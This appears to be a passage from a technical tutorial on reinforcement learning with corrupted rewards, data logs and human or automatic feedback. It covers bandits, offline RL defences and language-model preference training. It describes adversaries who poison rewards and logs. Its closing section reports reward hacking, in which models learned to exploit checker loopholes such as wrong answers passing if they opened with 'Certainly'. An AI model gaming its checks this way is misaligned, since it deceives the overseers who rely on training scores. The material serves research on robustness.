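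Any algorithm can be made to lose true reward in proportion to the total corruption $C$, even if it knows $C$. Gupta and colleagues show this with two arms whose true rewards are always 0 and 1. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, which uses $C$ units of corruption on average. The arms look identical during these rounds, so the learner can only guess. If each arm is equally likely to be the better one, any learner picks the worse arm in half of these rounds on average and loses $C$ in true reward.

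The same learner may appear to do well when measured by the altered rewards, because it receives unearned gains in the rounds where rewards were swapped. A builder should therefore restate any bound in terms of true rewards before relying on it.

### When the adversary sees the choice first

The layered algorithm, BARBAR and Tsallis-INF all rely on the adversary acting before the learner draws its arm. In the news-site example, the fake accounts see the article before responding, so they can wait until the site shows a rarely chosen article and falsify only that response. If Tsallis-INF shows the article with probability 0.001, it multiplies that one false loss by a thousand.

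A learner with very low regret on uncorrupted rewards is easy to attack. Any learner with regret $R$ when A has mean reward 0.4 and B has mean reward 0.5 plays A about $10R$ times. Now suppose A's true mean reward is 0.6, but an adversary removes 0.2 on average each time the learner plays A. The learner observes the same reward distributions as before, so it again plays A about $10R$ times. The total corruption is about $2R$, yet the learner loses 0.1 in nearly every round. If $R$ is 250, a total corruption of about 500 is enough.

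*Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) proves a limit of the same form for a pricing problem. If the algorithm doesn't know $C$ and has regret $R$ without corruption, some attack with $C=2R$ makes its regret grow in proportion to $T$.

Against such an adversary, the builder therefore has to choose a corruption budget in advance and accept higher regret. To withstand 10,000 false clicks when the gap is 0.1, the learner must accept regret above about 5,000 even when no clicks are false. Wider intervals work here because the $C/n$ term is valid whenever the adversary acts. Their regret of about 24,000 leaves room for improvement, but no method could reduce it to a few hundred.

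### Linear contextual bandits

In a linear contextual bandit, the expected reward is $x^\top\theta$, where $x$ is a list of $d$ features describing the visitor and the article, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. The learner estimates $\theta$ by regression, so a false reward for one article can also distort its predictions for others, particularly if the false reward comes from an unusual combination of features with little other data to outweigh it.

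An algorithm called CW-OFUL, which He and colleagues published in 2022, gives less weight to such observations. It measures how uncertain the current estimate is for the features $x_t$ and sets the observation's weight in the regression to

$$w_t=\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha}{u_t}\Big\},\qquad u_t=\sqrt{x_t^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}x_t}$$

where $\Sigma_t$ summarises the weighted data so far. After 100 similar observations at full weight, $u_t$ is about 0.1. The usual choice of $\alpha$ is $\sqrt d/C$. With four features and $C=100$, that is 0.02, so an observation with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.04, and one with an uncertainty below 0.02 gets full weight.

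With this weighting, one unit of false reward can move the prediction for features $x$ by at most $\alpha$ times the uncertainty at $x$. All $C$ units together can move it by at most $\sqrt d$ times that uncertainty, which is about the size of the ordinary statistical error. The learner can therefore account for the corruption by widening its confidence intervals by only a constant factor. However, it learns more slowly about rare visitors because their first responses get little weight.

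The regret is of order $d\sqrt T+dC$, which *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) describes as nearly optimal. If $C$ is unknown, the builder can set $\alpha$ as though it were $\sqrt T$. The regret is then of order $d\sqrt T$ as long as the true $C$ is no larger than $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 in a run of a million rounds, but there is no useful guarantee for larger $C$.

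Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, study a harder problem, in which one adversary chooses the true rewards and another falsifies what the learner observes after seeing its action. When $C$ is known, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$, compared with the best earlier bound of $\sqrt{d^3T}+dC$. For 20 features, 100 actions and a million rounds, this reduces the first term from about 89,000 to about 9,600, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee a second term that is smaller by more than logarithmic factors. In the same example, that term is about 20,000 when $C=1{,}000$, so limiting the number of false rewards may now help more than a better algorithm.

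### Corrupted rewards and transitions

In reinforcement learning, an adversary can falsify the next state as well as the reward, and a false next state is usually more harmful. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and 20 steps remain, a false reward changes one sample of an action's value by at most 1, but a false next state can change it by up to 20. If the estimate averages samples from 100 visits to that state and action, the false reward moves it by at most 0.01 and the false next state by at most 0.2.

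The defences for bandits carry over to reinforcement learning with some changes. If $C$ counts corrupted steps and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, a learner that adds a bonus to rarely tried actions can increase that bonus by about $HC/n$. A layered learner should draw its layer once per episode, because switching policy halfway would leave it with no complete run of either policy. According to Ito's review of related work, Lykouris and others extended corruption-robust learning to Markov decision processes in 2019. Wei, Dann and Zimmert showed in 2022 that, for small problems, a learner can limit the regret added by corruption to order $C$, even if both rewards and transitions are corrupt and it does not know $C$.

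Jin and Luo adapted the Tsallis-INF approach to episodic problems in 2020, and Masoudian and Seldin show that their tighter analysis applies there too. That adaptation assumes known transitions, so it protects only against false rewards.

These guarantees apply to problems with few enough states to count the visits to each one. PPO and SAC don't keep such counts, so anyone using them online cannot simply enlarge an exploration bonus and has to test the learner by giving it false rewards and transitions during training.

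### When the world has really changed

The corruption-robust methods treat the true mean rewards as fixed, so they can be slow to respond when a click rate falls because readers have lost interest. If a learner allows for 10,000 units of corruption, a genuine drop of 0.1 in the click rate takes 100,000 plays to exceed that allowance.

Sometimes rewards change by the same amount for every option. For example, clicks on all articles may fall at the weekend while the differences between articles stay the same. Zimmert and Seldin prove that Tsallis-INF keeps its logarithmic regret under such changes without modification. They also give examples in which UCB and Thompson sampling lose almost as much as a learner that never improves.

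If the best arm itself changes, comparing the learner with one fixed arm is no longer enough. The usual measure is dynamic regret, which compares it with the best arm of each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a\mu_{a,t}-\mu_{a_t,t}\Big)$$

To keep this low, a learner has to drop old observations or give them less weight. A sliding window uses only the most recent $W$ observations. Discounting multiplies the weight of every old observation by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. A restart discards everything at fixed intervals or when a detector finds a change, which suits sudden changes better than slow drift.

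The learner's memory should be long enough to average out noise and short enough to exclude outdated data. Suppose the news site shows an article 10,000 times a week, about 10% of visitors click on it, and the click rate can drift by 0.02 a week. An average over $w$ weeks has a standard error of $0.003/\sqrt w$, and drift can add an error of up to $0.01w$. The sum of the two is smallest, at 0.0085, when the window is about two days, or 2,900 visits. A one-week window raises it to 0.013. A discount factor of 0.9993 per visit gives the data about the same average age as the two-day window.

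Forgetting also affects how well the learner resists an attack. If UCB uses a window of 10,000 rounds in the example with arms A and B, the adversary has to repeat its attack in every window, which takes about 3,700 units of corruption over a million rounds instead of 66. But the learner also has to keep relearning that B is worse, which raises its regret from about 250 to about 8,800 when no rewards are corrupted. If all the corruption comes at the start, restarts are more efficient. Gupta and colleagues show that restarting active arm elimination at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on makes the regret from corruption additive in $C$, even if the learner doesn't know when the corruption ended.

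Whether a reward counts as corrupted sometimes depends on the system's purpose. Lykouris and colleagues treat ratings lowered by construction next to a restaurant as corrupted, because the construction makes the restaurant less pleasant for a while without changing its usual quality. But the lower ratings are accurate for someone choosing where to eat tonight. A recommender should respond to them if it serves tonight's customers and ignore them if it estimates long-term quality.

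As with the robot's log, the site cannot tell from the data alone which case applies. It could check a random sample of responses against purchases or verified accounts. If the click rate also falls among verified readers, interest has probably changed and a shorter window is appropriate. If it falls only among new accounts, the site should exclude those accounts before the learner uses their responses. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* points out that earlier corruption-robust bandit algorithms were designed for a single user, so they do not detect corrupted accounts.

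## Learning from a corrupted dataset

An offline learner cannot check a doubtful record by acting, so a false one stays in its log however long training lasts.

### The loss no offline method can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well any method can do against the adversary of the strong contamination model, with corruption rate $\epsilon$. They proved that the worst-case loss is at least of the order

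$$dH\epsilon$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. If the problem is small enough for a table, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs.

In the proof, the adversary falsifies records of the rarest state-action pair. Suppose a log covers 50 pairs and the adversary can falsify a fraction $\epsilon = 0.01$ of all records. The rarest pair makes up at most 2% of the log, so the adversary can falsify at least half of that pair's records. That is enough to raise the pair's average reward from 0.25 to 0.75. If another action in the same state has an average reward of 0.5, the learner cannot tell whether the first action is 0.25 better or 0.25 worse. In one of these cases it chooses the worse action and loses 0.25 per step. A longer log does not help, because the number of false records grows with it.

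Robust estimates of a single average do not get worse with dimension in this way. Here the learner needs a separate average for every pair, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. Once $d$ reaches $1/\epsilon$, the adversary can falsify every record of the rarest pair. The limit holds even if the adversary changes only rewards, and even if the learner decided how often to sample each pair.

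### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$, and it works backwards from the last step:

1. Split the log at random into $H$ parts, one for each step.
2. For step $h$, predict $r+\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ from $\phi(s,a)$ with a robust regression, whose error stays bounded when a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points is arbitrary.
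3. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ and clip the result to the range of possible values.
4. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as $\hat V_h(s)$.

If the log covers every combination of features well, the method needs neither a penalty nor the value of $\epsilon$. When reward noise is moderate, its loss from corruption is of order $H^3\epsilon/\xi$, where $\xi$ measures how well the log covers the least-covered combination. Since $\xi$ is at most $1/d$, this order is at best $H^3d\epsilon$, which matches the lower bound except for the power of $H$.

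With poor coverage, the penalty is necessary. For a table it is roughly

$$\Gamma(s,a)\approx H\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\nu(s,a)}}$$

where $\nu(s,a)$ is the pair's share of the log. The penalty for thin coverage in the first section shrinks as records accumulate, which is why a thousand invented lift trips could defeat it. This one depends on the share and stays the same size in a longer log.

Suppose the delivery robot's log has 10,000 records, with 1,000 from the lift, 1,000 from the ramp and 8,000 from the corridor, and nearly all the lift records are invented. If we treat each route as one decision and replace $H$ with 10, the largest possible value, then with $\epsilon=0.1$ the penalty is about 10 points for the lift, 10 for the ramp and 3.5 for the corridor, so the robot takes the corridor. It avoids the lift but also gives up the ramp, whose records were true, and loses about 0.8 points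 per delivery.

The guaranteed loss with poor coverage grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$, which is 0.1 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Ye and Yang (2023) improved on this in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* by giving uncertain records less weight, as CW-OFUL does for bandits. For linear problems with $n$ episodes and total corruption $\zeta$, the extra loss is proportional to the corruption, of order $d\zeta/n$, which matches the known lower bound. Their method also works with other function classes, but it requires $\zeta$ as an input.

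### Why the corruption rate must come from outside the log

These algorithms need to be told the amount of corruption because the log alone may not reveal it. Suppose action A makes up 5% of a log and has an average reward of 0.7, while action B makes up the other 95% and has an average of 0.5. The log may be accurate, but the same records could also result if A's true average were 0.3, lower than B's, and someone had changed 2% of the log by turning failures of A into successes.

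A learner guaranteed to find the best action when the log is accurate must choose A. If the log is corrupted, that choice loses 0.2 per decision, even though B, the better action, has excellent coverage. When A's share of the log is no larger than $\epsilon$, the loss can reach 0.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without full coverage, no offline method can do well on both accurate and corrupted data unless it is told which it has. An online learner, by contrast, could try A more often.

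### More features than records, and users who change

The loss in these results grows with the number of features, $d$, which is a problem when there are more features than records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only $s$ of the $d$ features matter, though the learner does not know which. If the log covers one good policy, they reduce the loss from order $H^3\sqrt{d\kappa\epsilon}$ to order $H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\epsilon}$. Here $\kappa$ measures how what that policy visits compares with what the log contains, much like $C^*$ in the first section. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the second expression is about 32 times smaller.

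Adding a sparse regression to value iteration is not enough, because the penalty for each state and action has to account for every set of features that might matter and becomes so large that the guarantee is meaningless. Tran and colleagues avoid these penalties by using an actor-critic method, which evaluates one policy at a time. The best regression for this method is too slow to compute in general. A fast alternative has a squared error that grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the corruption rate. At a rate of 1%, that part of the error is about ten times larger, ignoring constants.

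Another difficulty arises when the deployed policy changes its own environment, as the news site's recommendations may. Pollatos and colleagues repeatedly deploy a policy, collect a log, and compute a new policy with estimates that resist false records. They aim for a stable policy, which is the best choice in the environment it creates. They prove that the process ends near such a policy, with an error proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so cutting false records from 4% to 1% halves the error.

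The guarantee holds only if small changes in the policy have small effects on readers. The policy must also give every action some probability in every state, so the site would have to keep showing each article to some readers. Even then, a stable policy may not have the highest return, because another policy might shape readers' tastes in a way that earns more clicks.

### How each false element does damage

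Most of the practical defences build on IQL. It fits $Q(s,a)$ to the target $r+\gamma V(s')$, fits $V$ to the better $Q$ values in the log, and trains the policy to copy logged actions by maximising

$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

With $\beta=3$, an action whose $Q$ exceeds $V$ by 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one whose $Q$ equals $V$.

A false reward shifts one learning target by the size of the error, and random errors in both directions mostly cancel. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that offline methods tolerated small random reward errors so well that the researchers corrupted rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 in their tests. A false action links the outcome to an action that was never taken, and the policy may then copy that action. If a state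 is false, the policy learns a sensible action for the wrong situation.

As in online learning, false next states are worse than false rewards. The target includes $V(s')$, which is itself an estimate (this is called bootstrapping), so an error in it spreads to earlier steps. Suppose one record in ten for some action has a false next state valued 100 points above the true one. With $\gamma=0.99$, the action's estimated value rises by 9.9. This error enters the target for the step before, and 50 steps earlier on a route that always leads there, it is still about 6.

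A false next state may also lie where the network has no data, so the network's estimate of its value can be almost anything. Yang and colleagues found that false rewards hardly changed the distribution of the targets, but false next states gave it heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a normal distribution has.

### The D4RL corruption protocol

D4RL is a standard collection of datasets for offline learning. Yang and colleagues took its "medium-replay" data, which SAC agents generated during training, for simulated half-cheetah, walker and hopper robots. They corrupted one element at a time in a random 30% of the records.

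At scale 1, random corruption adds noise of up to one standard deviation to each component of a state, action or next state. Adversarial corruption searches within the same limits for the change that most lowers the value predicted by a network trained on the uncorrupted data. Adversarial corruption of rewards reverses their sign. After training, each policy runs in the undisturbed environment and is scored on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert.

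These tests are milder than the attacks allowed in Zhang and colleagues' theory. They corrupt records at random instead of concentrating on the rarest state-action pair, and most of the false values stay close to the true ones. A method that scores well with 30% of the records corrupted may therefore still fail if a person deliberately edits 30% of the log.

### Robust IQL

Robust IQL (RIQL) makes three changes to IQL. First, it rescales each component of the states and next states to mean 0 and variance 1, so that components with large values do not dominate.

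The second is to fit $Q$ with the Huber loss, as DROCO does for simulator records. With $x$ for the difference between target and estimate, the loss is

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/(2\delta) & |x|\le\delta\\ |x|-\delta/2 & |x|>\delta\end{cases}$$

With $\delta=1$ in the Huber loss, a target that is off by 100 affects the estimate no more than one that is off by 1. Yang and colleagues prove that using this loss recovers the right values under heavy-tailed errors, but only if the errors average zero, which an adversary can easily prevent. By the formula, a smaller $\delta$ makes the loss closer to the absolute error and more resistant to outliers, although their tuning advice describes a small $\delta$ as closer to the squared error.

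The third change is in how RIQL combines several estimates of $Q$. Standard IQL code trains two networks and uses the lower estimate. This lowers the values of corrupted records, on which the networks tend to disagree, but with heavy-tailed targets it can keep pushing values down without limit. RIQL trains up to five networks and uses a low quantile of their estimates. For estimates of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60, the mean is 20 and the lower quartile is 10. If the outlier is −40 instead of 60, the minimum is −40 but the lower quartile is 9.

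The table gives scores under random corruption, averaged over the three robots. Behaviour cloning copies the logged actions without using rewards, and EDAC is a pessimistic method that relies on a large set of value networks.

| False element | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 21.5 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
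| Next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| Average | 23.7 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 60.0 |

RIQL outscores IQL by 39 points when next states are corrupted and by 6 to 11 points when another field is corrupted. EDAC did best with corrupted actions but failed with corrupted states or next states, so the best method depends on which field of the log is unreliable. Under adversarial corruption, RIQL averaged 56.2 and IQL 33.1. However, RIQL scored only 8 on the walker and 24 on the hopper when adversarial changes to actions could reach two standard deviations.

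To find out why IQL is more robust than most methods, Yang and colleagues removed its components one at a time. When they trained the policy to maximise $Q$ directly instead of copying logged actions, the score fell almost to zero. They also prove that IQL's loss from corruption is at most of order $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$, where $\zeta$ is the total corruption across $N$ records. But the constant contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is uninformative unless the average corruption per record is below about 1/40,000.

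RIQL takes only about 6% longer to train than IQL. The main reservation is that the researchers tuned the number of networks, the quantile and $\delta$ separately for each robot and type of corruption, choosing from a grid of 24 combinations. Someone who has only a corrupted log cannot compare settings that way, and may get worse results.

### Avoiding bootstrapped targets

The Decision Transformer learns from a log to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its inputs are the recent states, actions and returns-to-go (the sum of rewards from each step to the end of the episode). When the trained model is used, the builder specifies a desired return. Training never uses a value estimate as a target, so a false reward changes the returns-to-go up to that point in its own episode but has no direct effect on other episodes.

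Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, added three protections to make the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT):

- **Embedding dropout:** during training, switch off a random 10% to 30% of the internal features that represent each input, so that the network does not depend on any one of them.
- **Gaussian weights:** multiply the loss on each action and reward by $e^{-\beta\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is now the prediction error. With $\beta=1$, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02.
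- **Data correction:** when an error is far above the usual level, replace the recorded action or reward with the prediction for the rest of training.

The last two assume that a record the network predicts badly is probably false. A rare but correct action, such as an emergency stop, can also be hard to predict, so RDT might overwrite it.

The benefit is clearest with small datasets. Xu and colleagues kept 10% of the episodes for the three robots and 1% for tasks with a robot hand. They also added kitchen tasks, whose datasets were already small. They corrupted 30% of the data at scale 1.

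| Corruption | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 |
| Adversarial | 25.5 | 30.1 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

UWMSG, the practical version of Ye and Yang's method, scored below 5 in both rows. With little data, the main difficulty seems to be learning a value function at all.

The ranking is different with full datasets. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the three robots, the plain Decision Transformer averaged 46.0 and RIQL 60.0. The transformer scored higher than RIQL with false states (51 against 39), probably because it also takes earlier states as input, but much lower with false actions (21 against 73), which are what it learns to predict.

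### Weighting by uncertainty and seeking flat minima

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduce TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. TRACER learns a distribution for the value of each action, and trains networks to predict each state, action and reward from the other elements and that value. The elements of a corrupted record tend to be inconsistent with one another, which widens the distribution. TRACER measures this spread by its entropy and gives less weight to records with high entropy. The paper reports clear gains over earlier methods, both when one element is corrupted and when several are corrupted at once.

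In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) object that false data may not always produce high uncertainty. The invented lift trips, for example, all agree, so weighting data by disagreement could give them more influence.

Xu and Chen leave the records alone and change the optimiser. They suspect that false data leads training into sharp minima, where a small change in the network's weights raises the loss steeply. Sharpness-aware minimisation takes each update in two parts. It first moves the weights $\theta$ a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss $L$ fastest,

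$$\theta'=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

and then applies the gradient measured at $\theta'$ to the original weights. This needs two gradient computations per update. Xu and Chen use it only for the network that learns $V$, where it helped most.

Xu and Chen tested false states, and a mixture of false states, actions and rewards. Sharpness-aware minimisation raised IQL's average score from 34.5 to 44.4 under random corruption and from 22.5 to 36.0 under adversarial corruption, and improved it in all 12 settings. RIQL's average rose from 34.0 to 39.5 under random corruption and from 38.2 to 40.1 under adversarial corruption. RIQL got worse in 4 of its 12 settings, once by more than 10 points, although Xu and Chen call the gains consistent. They used three training runs per setting and picked a value of $\rho$ for each robot and attack type, so the evidence is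 promising for IQL but weak for RIQL.

Without the new optimiser, RIQL did no better than IQL under random corruption in these tests. The tests did not include corrupted next states, where RIQL has most of its advantage.

### Corrupted training followed by a disturbed test

Most of these scores come from undisturbed test environments, but a robot whose sensor was faulty during data collection may well have a faulty sensor when deployed. Xu and colleagues trained policies on data with random errors in states, actions and rewards, then also disturbed the observations during testing. They either added a random error or generated several and used the one that changed the policy's action most.

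RDT stayed stable up to the largest disturbance tested, while RIQL and the plain Decision Transformer lost much of their performance. RORL, an offline method designed for disturbed observations, failed because it had learned from corrupted data. Methods that protect against errors during deployment therefore can't replace methods that protect against errors in the training data.

Choosing among random errors is a fairly weak attack, and a learned adversary like ATLA's might do more damage. The test also didn't vary friction or mass. RFQI accounts for changes in transitions but assumes the logged data accurately sample the nominal environment, so false next states would center its uncertainty set on the wrong transition model.

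### Inspecting a log and choosing a defence

1. **Estimate the corruption rate.** Check a random sample of records against an independent source, such as video or a second sensor. If 6 of 300 are false, the estimate is 2%, but a rate of 4% is still plausible and is the safer figure to use.
2. **Look for thin groups.** In a log of 50,000 records, 4% is 2,000. An adversary could have invented any group of similar states and actions with fewer records than that, so check these groups by hand or forbid the actions.
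3. **Find the unreliable field.** Each next state should equal the state in the following record of the same episode. Recompute rewards from the states where possible, and compare logged commands with what the motors did.
4. **Train behaviour cloning and IQL as baselines.** If extreme values dominate IQL's targets, suspect the next states.
5. **Choose a defence from the table**, starting with its default settings.
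6. **Add known errors.** Corrupt a further 5% of the log, once at random and once within the thinnest groups, and retrain. If a simulator exists, compare returns there. Otherwise, count how often the chosen action changes.

| What the inspection finds | Defence to try | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Few states or good linear features, and a limit on $\epsilon$ | Robust least-squares value iteration | Penalties reduce nearly every value to zero |
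| Large log, false next states | RIQL with five networks and $\delta=1$ | Value estimates keep falling; use a higher quantile |
| Small log with whole episodes | RDT | It replaces many actions that a manual check finds correct |
| Errors in several fields | TRACER | Genuine rare events, such as crashes, get very low weights |
| False states, IQL already in use | Sharpness-aware minimisation for $V$ | Results vary widely with $\rho$ or between training runs |
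| Users who respond to the policy | Repeated robust retraining | The policy keeps changing from one round to the next |

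## Training language models on unreliable feedback

The feedback used to train a language model is often a person's opinion of an answer or the result of a program that checks it. Either can be wrong, and the model then learns from incorrect rewards.

A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far and whose action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the only reward is a score for the finished answer, the whole answer can count as one action. Training then resembles a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the context and every possible answer as an arm. But an agent that calls tools, for example to search a database or book a flight, goes through a sequence of states, because each tool's response is added to the model's input.

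### Flipped preferences

Much of the training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as Brown and Young's formula for choices between objects, gives each answer a hidden reward $r$ and assumes

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If answer $a$ has a reward 1 higher than answer $b$, raters prefer $a$ 73% of the time, and the other 27% is honest disagreement. A flipped label is a recording error, such as when the rater preferred $a$ but the data lists $b$ as the winner. If raters prefer $a$ with probability $P$ and labels are flipped at rate $\varepsilon$, the data lists $a$ as the winner with probability $(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon(1-P)$.

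Flipped preference labels make good and bad answers look more alike. At a flip rate of 10%, a learner that treats the labels as correct estimates a reward gap of 1 as 0.78 and a gap of 5 as only 2.1. The better answer still gets the higher estimated reward, but the size of the gap also matters because training usually balances reward against a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for departing from the starting model. With $\beta=1$ and two answers that were equally likely at the start, a true gap of 5 should leave the worse answer with a probability of 0.7%, but the flips raise this to 10.5%.

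Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a pair in which $a$ won, the DPO loss is

$$L(a,b)=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The aim is a loss $\hat L$ that equals $L$ on average even though some labels are wrong. Try $\hat L(a,b)=x\,L(a,b)+y\,L(b,a)$. If $a$ truly won, the data shows this with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the reverse with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average of $\hat L$ is

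$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon y\big]L(a,b)+\big[\varepsilon x+(1-\varepsilon)y\big]L(b,a)$$

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0, which gives

$$\hat L(a,b)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(a,b)-\varepsilon\,L(b,a)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The weights are 1.125 and −0.125 at a flip rate of 10%, and 3 and −2 at 40%. Larger weights amplify label noise. For policies that are log-linear in known features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This factor is about 1.6 at 10% and 25 at 40%.

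The researchers tested the loss by training GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the labels. They also tested label smoothing, an earlier remedy that adds a share of the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. The table gives the mean true reward after training.

| Labels and method | DPO | PPO with a learned reward model |
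|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, no correction | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Plain DPO kept most of its reward on this easy task. On a public set of conversations, training Llama-2-7B with the corrected loss, set for a 10% flip rate, raised its win rate by 51% over the starting model. Plain DPO raised it by 46%.

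The correction needs a value for the flip rate, which the researchers suggest choosing by cross-validation. The correction also raises the risk that the model memorises false labels. Plain DPO gives a pair less weight in the gradient once the model ranks it as labelled, but the corrected loss adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to that weight. The film-review test hardly examined this risk, since DPO training made fewer than two passes over the data. In longer training, a growing gap between accuracy on training pairs and on held-out pairs would be a warning sign of memorisation.

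Bad data from before the preference stage also matters. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) mixed low-quality answers into the earlier fine-tuning data and left the preference data unchanged. The resulting DPO policy earned clearly less reward unless it moved far from its starting model.

### Preferences that someone has chosen to falsify

The corrected loss assumes that flips are random. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use the strong contamination model with corruption rate $\varepsilon$, although they call it Huber contamination. The attacker can rewrite the answers as well as the labels. Their method works in three stages:

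1. Fit a reward model, keep the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons that it finds most likely, refit on those, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
2. Collect all the reward models that explain the data nearly as well.
3. Choose a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them, using a corruption-robust offline method such as the robust value iteration of the last section.

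How much protection this gives depends on the data's coverage. If the data covers every combination of features, the loss is almost proportional to the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$, so reducing corruption from 4% to 1% reduces the loss to about a quarter of its original value. Under two weaker coverage assumptions, the loss grows with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the same reduction lowers it only to 50% or 71%.

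The first stage may also discard honest minority opinions, because the reward model assigns low probability to both unusual and false preferences. Mandal and colleagues assume linear rewards and transitions and report only preliminary simulations in a grid world, so these rates are not reliable forecasts for a language model.

### Errors in automatic checkers

For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with a reference or run tests. Training on such verdicts is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and fails a right one with probability $\rho^-$. A type of answer that is right with probability $q$ then earns on average

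$$(1-q)\rho^+ + q(1-\rho^-)=\rho^+ + Jq,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, $J$ (one minus the sum of the two error rates) is 0.7. An answer type that is right half the time then scores 0.45 on average, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.73. The difference between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.28, but the better type still scores higher. At $J=0$ the verdicts contain no information about correctness, and below zero wrong answers score higher on average than right ones.

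This holds only if the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the checker also passes half of all wrong answers written in a certain style. A method that uses this style and is right 30% of the time can then score up to 0.65, while a plain method that is right 60% of the time scores 0.52, so training would favour the less accurate method.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. When rules that compare final answers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers equivalent to the reference answer. Language models used as judges err more often by accepting wrong answers. One judge had a false-positive rate of 34% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The table shows how several kinds of error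 affected training, according to Gupta and Joshi.

| Error | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards reversed on 50% of questions | No learning |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions | Llama-3.1-8B collapsed |
| 10% of individual rewards reversed | Loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Wrong reference answers, taken from the model's own mistakes | Loss of 1.5 points at 10% of the data, 9.8 at 100% |
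| Wrong answers pass if they open with "Certainly" | Success stuck at 64.3% on arithmetic tasks |
| Wrong answers pass if they contain "python" | Success of 0.6%, against 85.6% without errors |

The error rate of the feedback is, by itself, a poor predictor of how well training will go. A model can tolerate many random errors, but a loophole in the feedback can ruin training if the model encounters it often enough to learn to exploit it. In one case, the model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time, probably because correct answers earned more reward.

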